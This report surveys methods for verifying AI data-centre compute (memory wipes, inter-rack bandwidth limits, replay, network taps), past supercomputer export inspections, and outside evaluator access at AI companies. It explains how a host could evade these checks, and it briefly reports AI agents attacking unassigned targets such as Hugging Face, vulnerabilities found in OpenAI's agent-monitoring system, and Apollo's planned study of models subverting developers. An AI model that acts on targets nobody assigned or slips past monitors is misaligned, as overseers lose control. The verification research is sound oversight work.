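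A host that trains in secret has to store the changed weights between steps. If the inspector could regularly make the host erase all its memory and reload only approved weights, the hidden progress would be lost unless the host had already sent it elsewhere. "Memory" here includes disks as well as the faster memory in and around the chips.

*Memory Wipes*, from the Sheffield research and development company Amodo, relies on a technique called proof of secure erasure, because an inspector can't confirm a deletion just by watching the host order it. In Amodo's tests, the host's machine overwrites its memory with numbers that the inspector can predict, then answers timed questions about randomly chosen locations, much as in the protocols for memory accounting. A machine that still held a hidden model would lack some of the numbers.

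Filling the 500 terabytes in a large rack with numbers sent from outside would take two to three hours, even over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo therefore has the machine calculate the numbers from a short starting value. Each number is a hash of earlier ones, so a host that has deleted some can recover them only by repeating a long chain of calculations. Amodo allowed one millisecond per reply, enough for its processor to calculate 40,900 hashes, and stored only numbers that would take at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild.

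Filling memory with hashes is slow because most of the hashes are intermediate steps. Filling 130 gibibytes as a single block would take 61 hours, because the machine would have to calculate about 2,000 hashes for every number it kept. Dividing the memory into many small blocks and filling them in parallel greatly reduced the time. Amodo's first published timings did not account for part of the requirement that stored numbers be hard to rebuild, and the company later issued a correction.

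Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. It then measured how long it took to fill memory on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips. Scaling up from those results, it estimated that filling the working memory and the chips' own memory on one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

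The disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive could in theory write 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes, once its fast cache was full. It averaged 160 mebibytes per second and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk space would take about 24 hours. This estimate comes from a single drive, and writing to several drives at once could shorten the time.

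The 43-minute figure doesn't cover the disks, the memory in network switches, the questioning that has to follow the filling, or the small area that the operating system needs while the wipe runs. Amodo hopes to keep that area below one gibibyte. Solid-state drives also have spare capacity that the computer normally can't reach, and a host could hide data there by rewriting a drive's internal software. All the connected devices must also be full at the same time, or the host could move hidden data from one to another during the wipe.

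The difference between the two estimates affects how often the host could practically wipe its memory. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of the host's working time. A 24-hour wipe would take up about the same share if done once a month, but a hidden job could then run for weeks between wipes. The host could avoid most of the delay by keeping disks outside the racks, and Amodo plans to study such layouts. Others see memory tests as a way to avoid installing new hardware. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed them as a basis for proving what a data centre is doing.

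### Limiting traffic between racks

In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips that hold copies of the model have to exchange corrections after every step before any of them can continue. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, each update is 10¹² bytes. If each rack can send only 10 megabytes per second, one update takes

10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

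A training step normally takes somewhere around ten seconds, so the limit would slow this kind of training about 10,000 times.

Inference needs far less traffic between racks, because one customer's answer doesn't depend on another's. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that a group of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second, needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second. Loading a new model exceeds any useful limit, so the host would have to get an exception, but the inspector could check the weights on a separate server first.

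Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on two servers with two A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images reached 700 kilobytes per second, below their chosen threshold of 1 megabyte per second. Generating video used less bandwidth than generating images because the chips spent longer computing each clip.

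They also trained a model with DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains alone for many steps before the groups combine their progress. The servers communicated only once every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The run still triggered the alarm because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

A host trying to avoid detection could send each update slowly instead of in a burst. The threshold would then have to limit speed rather than trigger an alarm. The test model had 8 billion weights, so an update at two bytes per weight would take more than four hours at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that the host could easily falsify their readings, because the monitoring software ran on the host's own machines. The software took a sample only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts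 until they added up to more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, which triggered a second alarm.

### Training that communicates rarely

The 10,000-fold slowdown assumes that the host keeps training in the ordinary way. Developers have already used a method called SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Its 20 copies exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them to 1/146 of the size they would have at four bytes per weight.

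The same compression would shrink an update for a trillion-weight model from 4 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes. Sending it at 10 megabytes per second would take about 46 minutes, and the 30 ten-second training steps between exchanges would take five minutes, so training would be about 10 times slower rather than 10,000 times. If the groups could wait 500 steps between exchanges, as in the DiLoCo test, they would compute for 83 minutes each time. They could send the previous update during those 83 minutes, so the limit might not slow them at all.

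Nobody knows whether these figures would hold at the largest scale. A frontier data centre might need thousands of copies of a model, and the more copies work separately, the less they may gain from combining their progress. In a controlled comparison, a model with 2 billion weights, trained in 16 copies with milder compression, did as well as one trained normally. There is no such comparison for Covenant-72B, so it is unclear how much the method reduced its quality. The slowdown from a 10-megabyte limit could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of thousands.

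*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses models that train separately for about 10,000 chip-hours before merging. A rack of 100 chips could then train for four days without communicating. In that time, a link of 10 megabytes per second can carry about 3.5 terabytes, enough for more than three uncompressed updates. With a daily wipe, the rack could send out at most 864 gigabytes before losing its progress, so the host would have to compress the update or merge more often. Wipes and bandwidth limits therefore work better together than separately.

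The host can also get around the limits in reinforcement learning by generating the attempts on the declared racks and training at a secret site. New weights would have to come in through the limited link, where even a 3-gigabyte part of the model would take about eight hours at 100 kilobytes per second. The attempts would have to leave disguised as answers from the declared model, using whatever mismatches are allowed in replay. The article argues that this could work because the host would need to send out only its best attempts and could use slightly outdated weights.

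It concludes that current prototypes would probably not slow training much. It would help to wipe memory every few minutes, account for nearly all of the site's computing, or reduce hidden data to less than 0.01% of the output. The limit from Rinberg and colleagues is 50 times higher than that, and even the 43-minute wipe is too slow. The author has since become more optimistic and now thinks more exact replay and proofs of memory use are probably workable.

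### Pilots and hostile testing

Few of these tests have included a determined opponent.

| Method | Largest test | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Replay to detect an altered model (Karvonen and colleagues) | Model with 30 billion weights | One simple disguise, which failed |
| Replay to detect hidden data (Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues) | Model with 32 billion weights | Succeeded at low data rates if the attacker knew the seed |
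| Bandwidth alarm (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | Four chips in two servers | One DiLoCo run, which failed; no false readings |
| Memory wipe (Amodo) | One server | None; Amodo ran both sides |
| Traffic hashing (Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*) | One 400-gigabit link | None; Amodo generated the traffic |

The hashing tests are part of Amodo's work on network taps. A server with a 32-core processor could hash all the traffic on a 400-gigabit link if the packets were at least 1,500 bytes long, but it fell behind with smaller ones. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network processor that might have replaced the server, reached only 162 gigabits per second, so Amodo concluded that it was unsuitable. Putting a server on every link would take up a lot of space in a data centre, so the company plans to try chips that engineers can reconfigure for a single task.

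The choice of hash function could also cause trouble. The fastest ones in these tests need a secret key, which the inspector's device would hold. But in the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the host recalculates every hash to make sure that nothing else leaves the site, and it couldn't do that without the key. BLAKE3 needs no key, but it kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. The company was still building it in August 2026, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* by Tom Milton, who runs Amodo. Milton wants the UK AI Security Institute to test whether it can disguise training as inference in such a system. He also estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on verification, though Amodo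 would benefit from more public funding.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the company's pilot, which centres on hostile testing. The pilot uses two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that also runs its ordinary work on them. Lucid's equipment is meant to establish where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded on them. The institute's specialists will try to defeat the equipment by falsifying power readings, forging the chips' certificates, hiding network traffic and tampering with the hardware. Lucid doesn't see their plan in advance, and the two sides agree before testing begins to publish the results even if the equipment fails.

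The targets include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10%, and detecting any movement of the chips and any traffic above the agreed limit. Lucid Computing also plans to develop a replay system for the institute's specialists to attack. It cites a review by Amodo that lists hostile testing of replay as not yet started, and replay server security and tap installation as behind schedule. Lucid has given itself 18 months and accepts that 16 chips will not show how to protect a site with 100,000. It also offers free space at a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, to researchers who promise to publish what they find, but its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee them any AI chips.

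## Past inspections of exported supercomputers and weapons sites

Engineers have only begun to test inspection methods for AI data centres, but by the 1980s the United States was trying to control how foreign buyers used its fastest computers. A supercomputer that forecast the weather could also help to design a nuclear weapon, so American officials attached conditions to sales and later sent inspectors. When buyers let them in, the inspectors could usually confirm where a computer was, but they seldom learned what it was calculating.

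### The Cray in Delhi

In 1986 India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150 hours. The United States had never sold one to a non-Western country. US officials feared that India would use it for military purposes or let the technology reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

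Talks on safeguards stalled for a year. The Americans wanted their own people to operate the computer and to make surprise inspections, and India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. The two sides reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. They kept its terms secret, but observers widely believed that the United States had dropped both demands.

When the governments signed the final agreements in October 1987, India accepted a one-processor Cray XMP-14 instead of the faster, two-processor XMP-24 it had asked for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The lower speed gave the United States some protection that did not depend on inspectors, because a slower computer limits every kind of misuse.

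It is unclear how much control the Americans had on site. Martin and Raghuram (1996) write in *Fray over Cray* that the computer was under "direct US security" at Delhi's weather forecasting centre until 1994. This seems to conflict with the reports from 1986. The final terms may have been stricter than the tentative ones, or the Americans may have guarded the computer without operating it.

Stuart Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993) recounts Indian press reports that the centre had turned away aeronautical engineers who tried to use the weather computer for urgent work on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray's officials cited this as proof that the safeguards worked. The evidence is fairly good, since it came from newspapers that were complaining about American highhandedness. But these engineers had asked openly for a forbidden use, so the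 episode does not show whether an approved user ever ran a forbidden program under the name of weather research.

A second sale fell through over the same issue. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the US government spent two years arguing over how to make sure India would not use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up waiting in December 1992. By then its scientists had built their own supercomputer, the Param, by linking as many as 256 small computers that anyone could buy. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, though far weaker than Cray's best models.

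Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, thought this vindicated the policy, because India's ability to build a computer was no reason to sell it a better one. Cray's Lisa Kjaer complained that the government had created a competitor. By refusing the sale, the United States also lost the chance to inspect. India could use its own machines for anything, including its nuclear programme. The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that officials from the US Department of Energy could not get access to test the Param's speed (GAO 1998).

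### What a safeguard plan required

American officials set out their conditions in a safeguard plan. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper by American and Russian specialists, describes the rules in force at the time. The plan applied to computers rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. A single AI chip at the example site is roughly two million times as fast as a computer at that threshold.

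Some of the rules were "hard" controls, meant to make misuse difficult. People from restricted countries could not enter the computer room, managers kept strict control of passwords, and only selected applications could run. The computer could not be connected to a network or a remote terminal. Other rules were "soft" controls, meant to detect misuse afterwards. Staff had to store usage logs securely and inspect them every day, record how each program behaved as it ran, and monitor the load on the processor.

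The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security later published a standard safeguard plan for buyers to sign, in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The buyer promised not to use the computer for nuclear explosives, missiles for weapons of mass destruction, or chemical or biological weapons, and not to upgrade it without permission. Security staff had to monitor the site round the clock, approve every user, inspect programs when necessary and keep logs for at least two years. American officials could come at short notice to analyse the software, read current and old logs, and check who the users were. However, the bureau required only a signed certificate from most commercial buyers.

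The plan also required authorisation for "computational access", which meant being able to create, load or run a program. Looking up stored data or entering a bank transaction into an approved program did not count. An AI company's customers are in a similar position to someone entering a bank transaction, since they send questions to a model but normally cannot replace it.

Controls on exported supercomputers could be severe. When the Hong Kong Observatory bought a Cray for weather forecasting, it planned to keep the machine behind a glass wall with cameras running 24 hours a day. Tech Monitor reported that Chan Chik-cheung, one of the observatory's senior forecasters, could see the computer but was not allowed to use it. Chan said the Americans were worried because a machine that could model the atmosphere could model anything else, including a nuclear bomb.

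Safeguards on exported supercomputers could also disappear when officials changed a definition. Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a computer intended for an Israeli site that was closed to American personnel. A US government committee voted against the sale, and a Cray official said the machine would have gone "into a black hole". The government then stopped counting computers below 7,000 MTOPS as supercomputers, so the sale could go ahead without a safeguard plan.

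### Permitted and forbidden work that looks the same

Milhollin doubted that even full access would be enough. Writing in The Washington Post (1990) against proposed supercomputer sales to Brazil, Israel and India, Milhollin noted that the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer would be free to calculate airflow around a plane's nose and wings, and that the calculations for a missile are basically the same. Hebrew University could study nuclear fusion with the same computations that a hydrogen bomb designer would use. An inspector could read every log and program at either site and see only what the buyer had declared.

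The article also questioned the cost and the inspectors' competence. Embraer's purchase was worth only $400,000, so several visits a year would soon cost taxpayers more than the seller earned. The government had not yet decided who the inspectors would be or what they needed to know.

Goodman and colleagues partly agreed. They wrote that logs could show who ran which programs, for how long and with what resources, which gave a useful general idea of how a site used its computer. But logs could not show what larger problem a program was helping to solve. They also saw a drawback in very strict control, because a host can show that it is trustworthy only if it has some opportunity to cheat.

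They therefore proposed staged access, in which the host would earn more freedom over time. In one example, a Russian university would receive a modest supercomputer controlled exclusively by its manufacturer and Western export officials. It would run only Western programs or specially approved Russian ones. Next, Russian and Western scientists would use it for joint projects, supervised by a commission that included the scientists themselves. Later stages would admit more users, add processors and let Russians do more of the monitoring. The hard controls would be lifted first, while the logs and other soft controls would stay until the two sides had built a high level of trust.

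Joint projects would answer the objection about competence, since colleagues working on the same problem are much better able than a visiting official to notice an odd program. The prospect of an upgrade would also give the host a reason to comply. But the plan depended on people who shared an interest in keeping the project going, and its authors doubted that Russia had a civilian authority strong enough to prevent misuse.

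### Visits after delivery

In 1996 the US government stopped requiring licences for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian buyers, and left exporters to judge which buyers were civilian. The next year, several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without licences. Congress responded with a law, enacted on 18 November 1997, requiring the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to any of 50 countries of concern.

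According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), pairs of agents checked exported computers on trips of two or three weeks, and embassy staff made other visits. They were supposed to read each computer's serial number, look for upgrades, ask who had remote access and decide whether the computer's use matched its stated purpose. They also looked for indirect signs, such as military ownership or security that seemed too strict for a commercial building.

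The table gives the results for the law's first year.

| Destination | Computers exported | Checked | Why the others went unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 105 left before China allowed checks, 82 fell outside its terms, 3 requests were pending |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | Mostly planned or pending visits |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | Mostly pending requests |
| India | 29 | 20 | Planned visits |
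| Other countries | 55 | 20 | Mostly planned visits |
| Total | 390 | 104 | |

The Commerce Department reported all 104 completed checks as favourable, which meant that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of sale. In another check, agents found their only suspected violation, in which a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. The department was still investigating, so it counted that check as incomplete and left it out of the 104.

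Even the completed checks revealed little about how the computers were used. In 1998, GAO concluded that such visits, as officials traditionally carried them out, established only that the computer was physically present. The visiting officials had no computer training, and specialists from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily conceal what a computer was doing. Experts could have learned more by examining data inside the machine, but this would have been expensive and intrusive. Johnson (2000), testifying to the Senate for GAO that May, repeated that the visits did not verify use.

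The 104 favourable results are thus reasonable evidence that those computers had not been moved, but very weak evidence about what they calculated. More visits of the same kind would not have improved the evidence about use, because inspectors could not have recognised a violation from such a visit.

Officials had stronger powers than they used. Some licences allowed them to read a computer's logs, visit at short notice or monitor it remotely. Commerce officials told GAO that they had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring and no longer reviewed logs, though they might have reviewed them in the past. They considered the exporter responsible for watching the buyer, but an exporter might hope to make another sale. Some exporters did not know who had the computer, and one had recorded the purpose of several sales as "resale".

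The Commerce Department argued that the 1997 law took agents away from investigations, and that computers were becoming so powerful and cheap that it would soon be impossible to check them all. GAO replied that the department could not name a case it had neglected as a result, or show when checking them all would become impossible. The department's concern about the trend was reasonable, though. In July 1999 the government raised the licensing threshold for civilian buyers in these countries from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS, but visits were still required for computers starting at 2,000 MTOPS.

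GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) looked at all goods with both civilian and military uses and found similar weaknesses. Between 2000 and 2002, officials completed 428 checks in countries of concern, covering about 6% of the licences approved for those countries, and rated 82% of the checks favourable. In 62 of the favourable cases, no agent had seen the item. At one Russian importer, all but one of the thermal cameras were away on demonstrations, so the agents relied on the company's word.

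Many visits did not cover the conditions of sale. Nine of the 25 companies the auditors spoke to said nobody had asked about the conditions, and only five had a copy of them. Of the 26 agents who answered a survey, about two-thirds found it easy to assess conditions on digital computers, but about three-quarters did not find it easy for information systems, a category that included software. This fits the earlier finding that visitors could examine a machine much more easily than what it was used for.

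Training helped in at least one case. Before a visit to China in February 2003, a team of government engineers spent a day learning about the chip-making equipment they would inspect and how to tell whether the buyer was obeying the licence. After examining the equipment, they concluded that the buyer was. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendations on training but objected that GAO had exaggerated the role of such visits in enforcing licences. GAO replied that the department's own guidance described the visits as the first line of defence after export.

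### Visits that the host government helps arrange

China did not allow these visits before June 1998, because it considered them an infringement of its sovereignty. That month its trade ministry and the US Commerce Department reached a nonbinding arrangement that permitted them under certain conditions. The arrangement did not cover the 105 computers that had already arrived since the American law took effect. Another 82 arrived later without the certificate that the arrangement called for, in which the Chinese government identifies the end user.

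The United States was partly at fault. The Commerce Department did not require exporters to get the certificates until early 1999, so most of the new shipments fell outside the arrangement it had negotiated. It then told GAO that asking to see those computers would be futile. As a result, officials checked only one of 191 computers in China, where Congress had the most reason to want checks. Elsewhere, they checked 103 of 199.

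Several countries besides China limited visits. Britain, France and Germany carried out the checks themselves instead of letting American officials do so, and sent Washington the results, GAO found in 1998. India blocked some visits until 2003, then opened every site that the agents asked to see. Hong Kong did not require notice of visits. The Chinese government required the Americans to follow a set procedure and, according to Commerce officials, limited the number of checks each year, GAO reported in 2004.

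A host government that helps arrange visits can choose which ones take place and warn the buyer. But in China the alternative had been no visits. The sovereignty objection was also little evidence of guilt, since American allies refused entry too. The British, French and German governments gave the United States a report on each computer, but the United States had to trust the government that wrote it. This arrangement can work between allies but is much less useful between rivals.

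The terms of access could also be secret. In a later programme, the United States let approved Chinese companies import certain goods without individual licences or the usual visits. The companies agreed to reviews of their records and, if American officials wanted them, on-site reviews. eWeek reports that auditors found no agreement with China on conducting the on-site reviews, and that the Commerce Department cited a classified 2004 agreement in reply. Because that agreement was classified, nobody outside the two governments could judge whether the auditors or the department was right.

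The United States has recently had trouble using the access it has. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers all kinds of goods sent to China and Hong Kong. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, officials selected 642 of 9.35 million exports for a check, or about one in 14,600. If they had chosen at random, the chance of selecting at least one of a buyer's 100 diverted shipments would have been 0.7%. In practice, specialists use shipping records and intelligence to pick the riskiest shipments, which should raise that chance by an unknown amount.

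The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open in the bureau's records. Officials had never carried out 23 of them and had not closed the other 76 by the deadline. Half of those 76 had been open more than a year. As a result, the bureau had not put the Chinese companies involved in 13 checks with unsatisfactory findings on its watch list. Managers learned about the backlog only from the audit. One supervisor partly blamed the bureau's software, which could not send reminders, so officials had to look up each case by hand.

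The bureau now has a separate rating, "unverified", for visits that officials cannot complete, for example because the buyer refuses to cooperate or restricts access. Both this rating and an unfavourable one should lead to further action. This is better than accepting a company's word, but only if someone records the rating and acts on it.

### Inspection promises at nuclear sites

Milhollin argued against the supercomputer sales partly by citing the records of Brazil, Israel and India on nuclear sites. All three had accepted inspections or limits on use in return for imports, and according to The Washington Post article, each was breaking those commitments in a different way.

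Brazil bought West German nuclear equipment and agreed that the IAEA could check that the equipment was not being used for a weapons programme. Over the next ten years, Brazil reported none of the many deliveries. Inspectors can visit only places they know about, so Brazil prevented inspections without having to turn anyone away. An AI company that left a data centre out of its declarations would prevent inspections in much the same way.

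Israel imported heavy water, which certain reactors need, for its reactor at Dimona. It had promised to let Norway verify that the water would not help to make bombs, but repeatedly rejected Norway's demands to inspect. Norway knew what it wanted to check and had a written right to check it, but Israel controlled the site and could keep the water after breaking its promise.

The dispute with India was about what an agreement meant. India had promised to use plutonium from two American-supplied reactors at Tarapur only for peaceful purposes. By 1990 it was threatening to declare the material free for weapons, based on an interpretation of the sales agreement that Milhollin called absurd. There was enough plutonium for about 320 Nagasaki-sized bombs. Even a precise measurement by an inspector would not have settled whether India was allowed to use it for weapons.

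Milhollin was campaigning against the sales and did not present the three governments' replies. As Auerbach noted, India consistently denied trying to build a bomb. It had set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974, and it tested nuclear devices in May 1998. The tests do not show that India used either the Tarapur plutonium or the Delhi Cray to make the devices.

An Energy Department study cited by GAO found that data from nuclear tests might let India and Pakistan make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their weapons programmes. A computer that posed little danger when sold could therefore become more dangerous without any change to its hardware. The same could happen with AI chips if their owner obtained better training methods or a stolen model.

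### Applying this experience to AI data centres

Location checks used for other exports should also work well for AI chips, because each chip has a serial number and can be in only one place. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a State Department programme that checks American arms exports before and after shipment, as a model for tracking AI hardware. They credit it with building confidence between the parties as well as uncovering violations.

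The number of chips is a much bigger problem than the number of supercomputers was. In the early 1990s, Cray had just over 300 of its main computers installed worldwide, and Goodman and colleagues thought such machines were fairly easy to track. They recommended greatly reducing controls on most products once manufacturers had sold 100,000 units, because that many would be nearly impossible to contain. The example site alone has that many chips, but they are all in one large building, which is easier to watch than 100,000 computers on separate desks.

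Cost should be less of an obstacle at a large data centre. Inspections could cost more than a $400,000 sale was worth, but they would be a small part of the data centre's budget, even if they required permanent staff and special equipment.

The biggest difference from nuclear inspections is that a calculation leaves no physical residue. The Tarapur plutonium still existed years after the reactors made it. Once a program has finished, the only evidence may be its results and whatever records the host keeps. The supercomputer safeguards therefore required two years of logs, but the logs came from software on the buyer's own computer. Hash commitments and network taps would make such records much harder to rewrite, and replay would add a test that the standard safeguard plan did not include.

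Advance notice weakens checks on use more than checks on location. With a week's notice, a buyer who has sold a supercomputer to a military laboratory cannot easily get it back, but a host needs much less time to stop a forbidden training run, move the weights and delete the files. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspections of data centres will be able to detect unauthorised training only if the chips keep logs of their activity. Visits are still useful for confirming that the logging equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it.

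Many of the old controls on users do not suit a commercial AI service. A weather centre could operate with a short list of approved scientists and no network connection, but an AI company may serve millions of customers over the internet. An inspector would have to control the model and the traffic rather than the users.

Milhollin's objection about identical calculations applies to some AI rules more than others. A ban on training is easier to verify than a ban on using a supercomputer for missiles, because training has steps that inference lacks, while airflow around a wing and airflow around a missile involve the same mathematics. The objection would still apply to a rule about the purpose of inference. If an agreement allowed a model to help design aircraft but not missiles, replay could confirm which model ran and what it answered, but an inspector might still be unable to tell whether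 the answer was for an aircraft or a missile.

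## What outside evaluators are allowed to see inside AI companies

The American officials who checked exported supercomputers usually saw the machine but learned little about what it was used for. By contrast, outside evaluators at AI companies can now read internal documents, test unreleased models and question the people who train them, but their job has been to judge the models' risks rather than to account for the company's chips.

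### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to a Reuters story on CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues.

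Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Architecture is a model's design, which normally includes the number and arrangement of its weights. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share architecture, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it. The six evaluators also work apart from the rest of METR, and colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

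METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's approval. Other evaluators have fewer rights, depending on their tier.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Redactions | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations of agreed subjects | Only with Anthropic's approval | No separate limit, since Anthropic approves the whole text | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
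| 2 | More information than in tier 1 | No approval needed | Allowed, but the evaluator can challenge them publicly | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's, apart from the three excluded subjects | No approval needed | Only in narrow categories set in advance, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly | METR |

An evaluator that challenges a redaction still cannot reveal what Anthropic removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR as saying its report would openly describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed terms for all developers, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

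UA.News reports that Anthropic can redact customer data, legally privileged material and architecture in the third tier, while CNA describes the same subjects as off limits. Both could be right, since an evaluator might come across such information by accident. If UA.News's list is complete, METR could publish the total number of Anthropic's chips. But Anthropic would probably object, because it gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it cannot share publicly.

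### How the arrangement came about

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and agents running on OpenAI's models had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face.

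Amodei proposed embedded evaluators at every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic would take the first step alone, and Amodei asked governments to make other companies follow. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

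Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Dario Amodei admits in an essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The company's disclosures could therefore be correct but incomplete.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching promise the same day, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

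In late September, President Donald Trump and executives from leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. But it set no procedure for these reviews, so each company had to negotiate the details with its evaluators.

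Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express, reported, citing sources, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. In negotiations, the companies and evaluators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

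Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. This matters for verifying the use of computing power because a company can treat almost any figure about its chips or training runs as confidential.

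### Access at OpenAI

METR had already learned at OpenAI how much a company can affect an investigation by choosing which records to hand over. In 2026, it investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The Indian Express reports that the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts of the agents' work, and OpenAI provided a more complete set only on the last visit. METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually had. They had noticed the gaps only because the transcripts they already had showed that something was missing, and an unrecorded training run might leave no such clue.

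In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found new vulnerabilities.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what an assessment needs, the evaluators may see checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the staff responsible. This may go further than Anthropic's arrangement in one respect, because source code can reveal a model's architecture. However, OpenAI decides what access to give for each assessment, and it offers only some of the resources its own researchers use.

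Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest example of such access. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports, on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of changes made during training. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

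One claim Apollo will test is that OpenAI's models have not attempted such subversion during internal use. Like "inference only", this is a negative claim, so a selection of transcripts could disprove it but not prove it.

thezvi considers the four evaluators well chosen and the investigations valuable, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI says they fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. Both statements may be true, since the accord set no particular level of access.

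### What evaluators have learned about computing power

Anthropic withholds information about model architecture from METR unless it makes an exception. However, it cites the sensitivity of compute information as a reason to let evaluators see what the public cannot, and METR has already seen a good deal of compute information.

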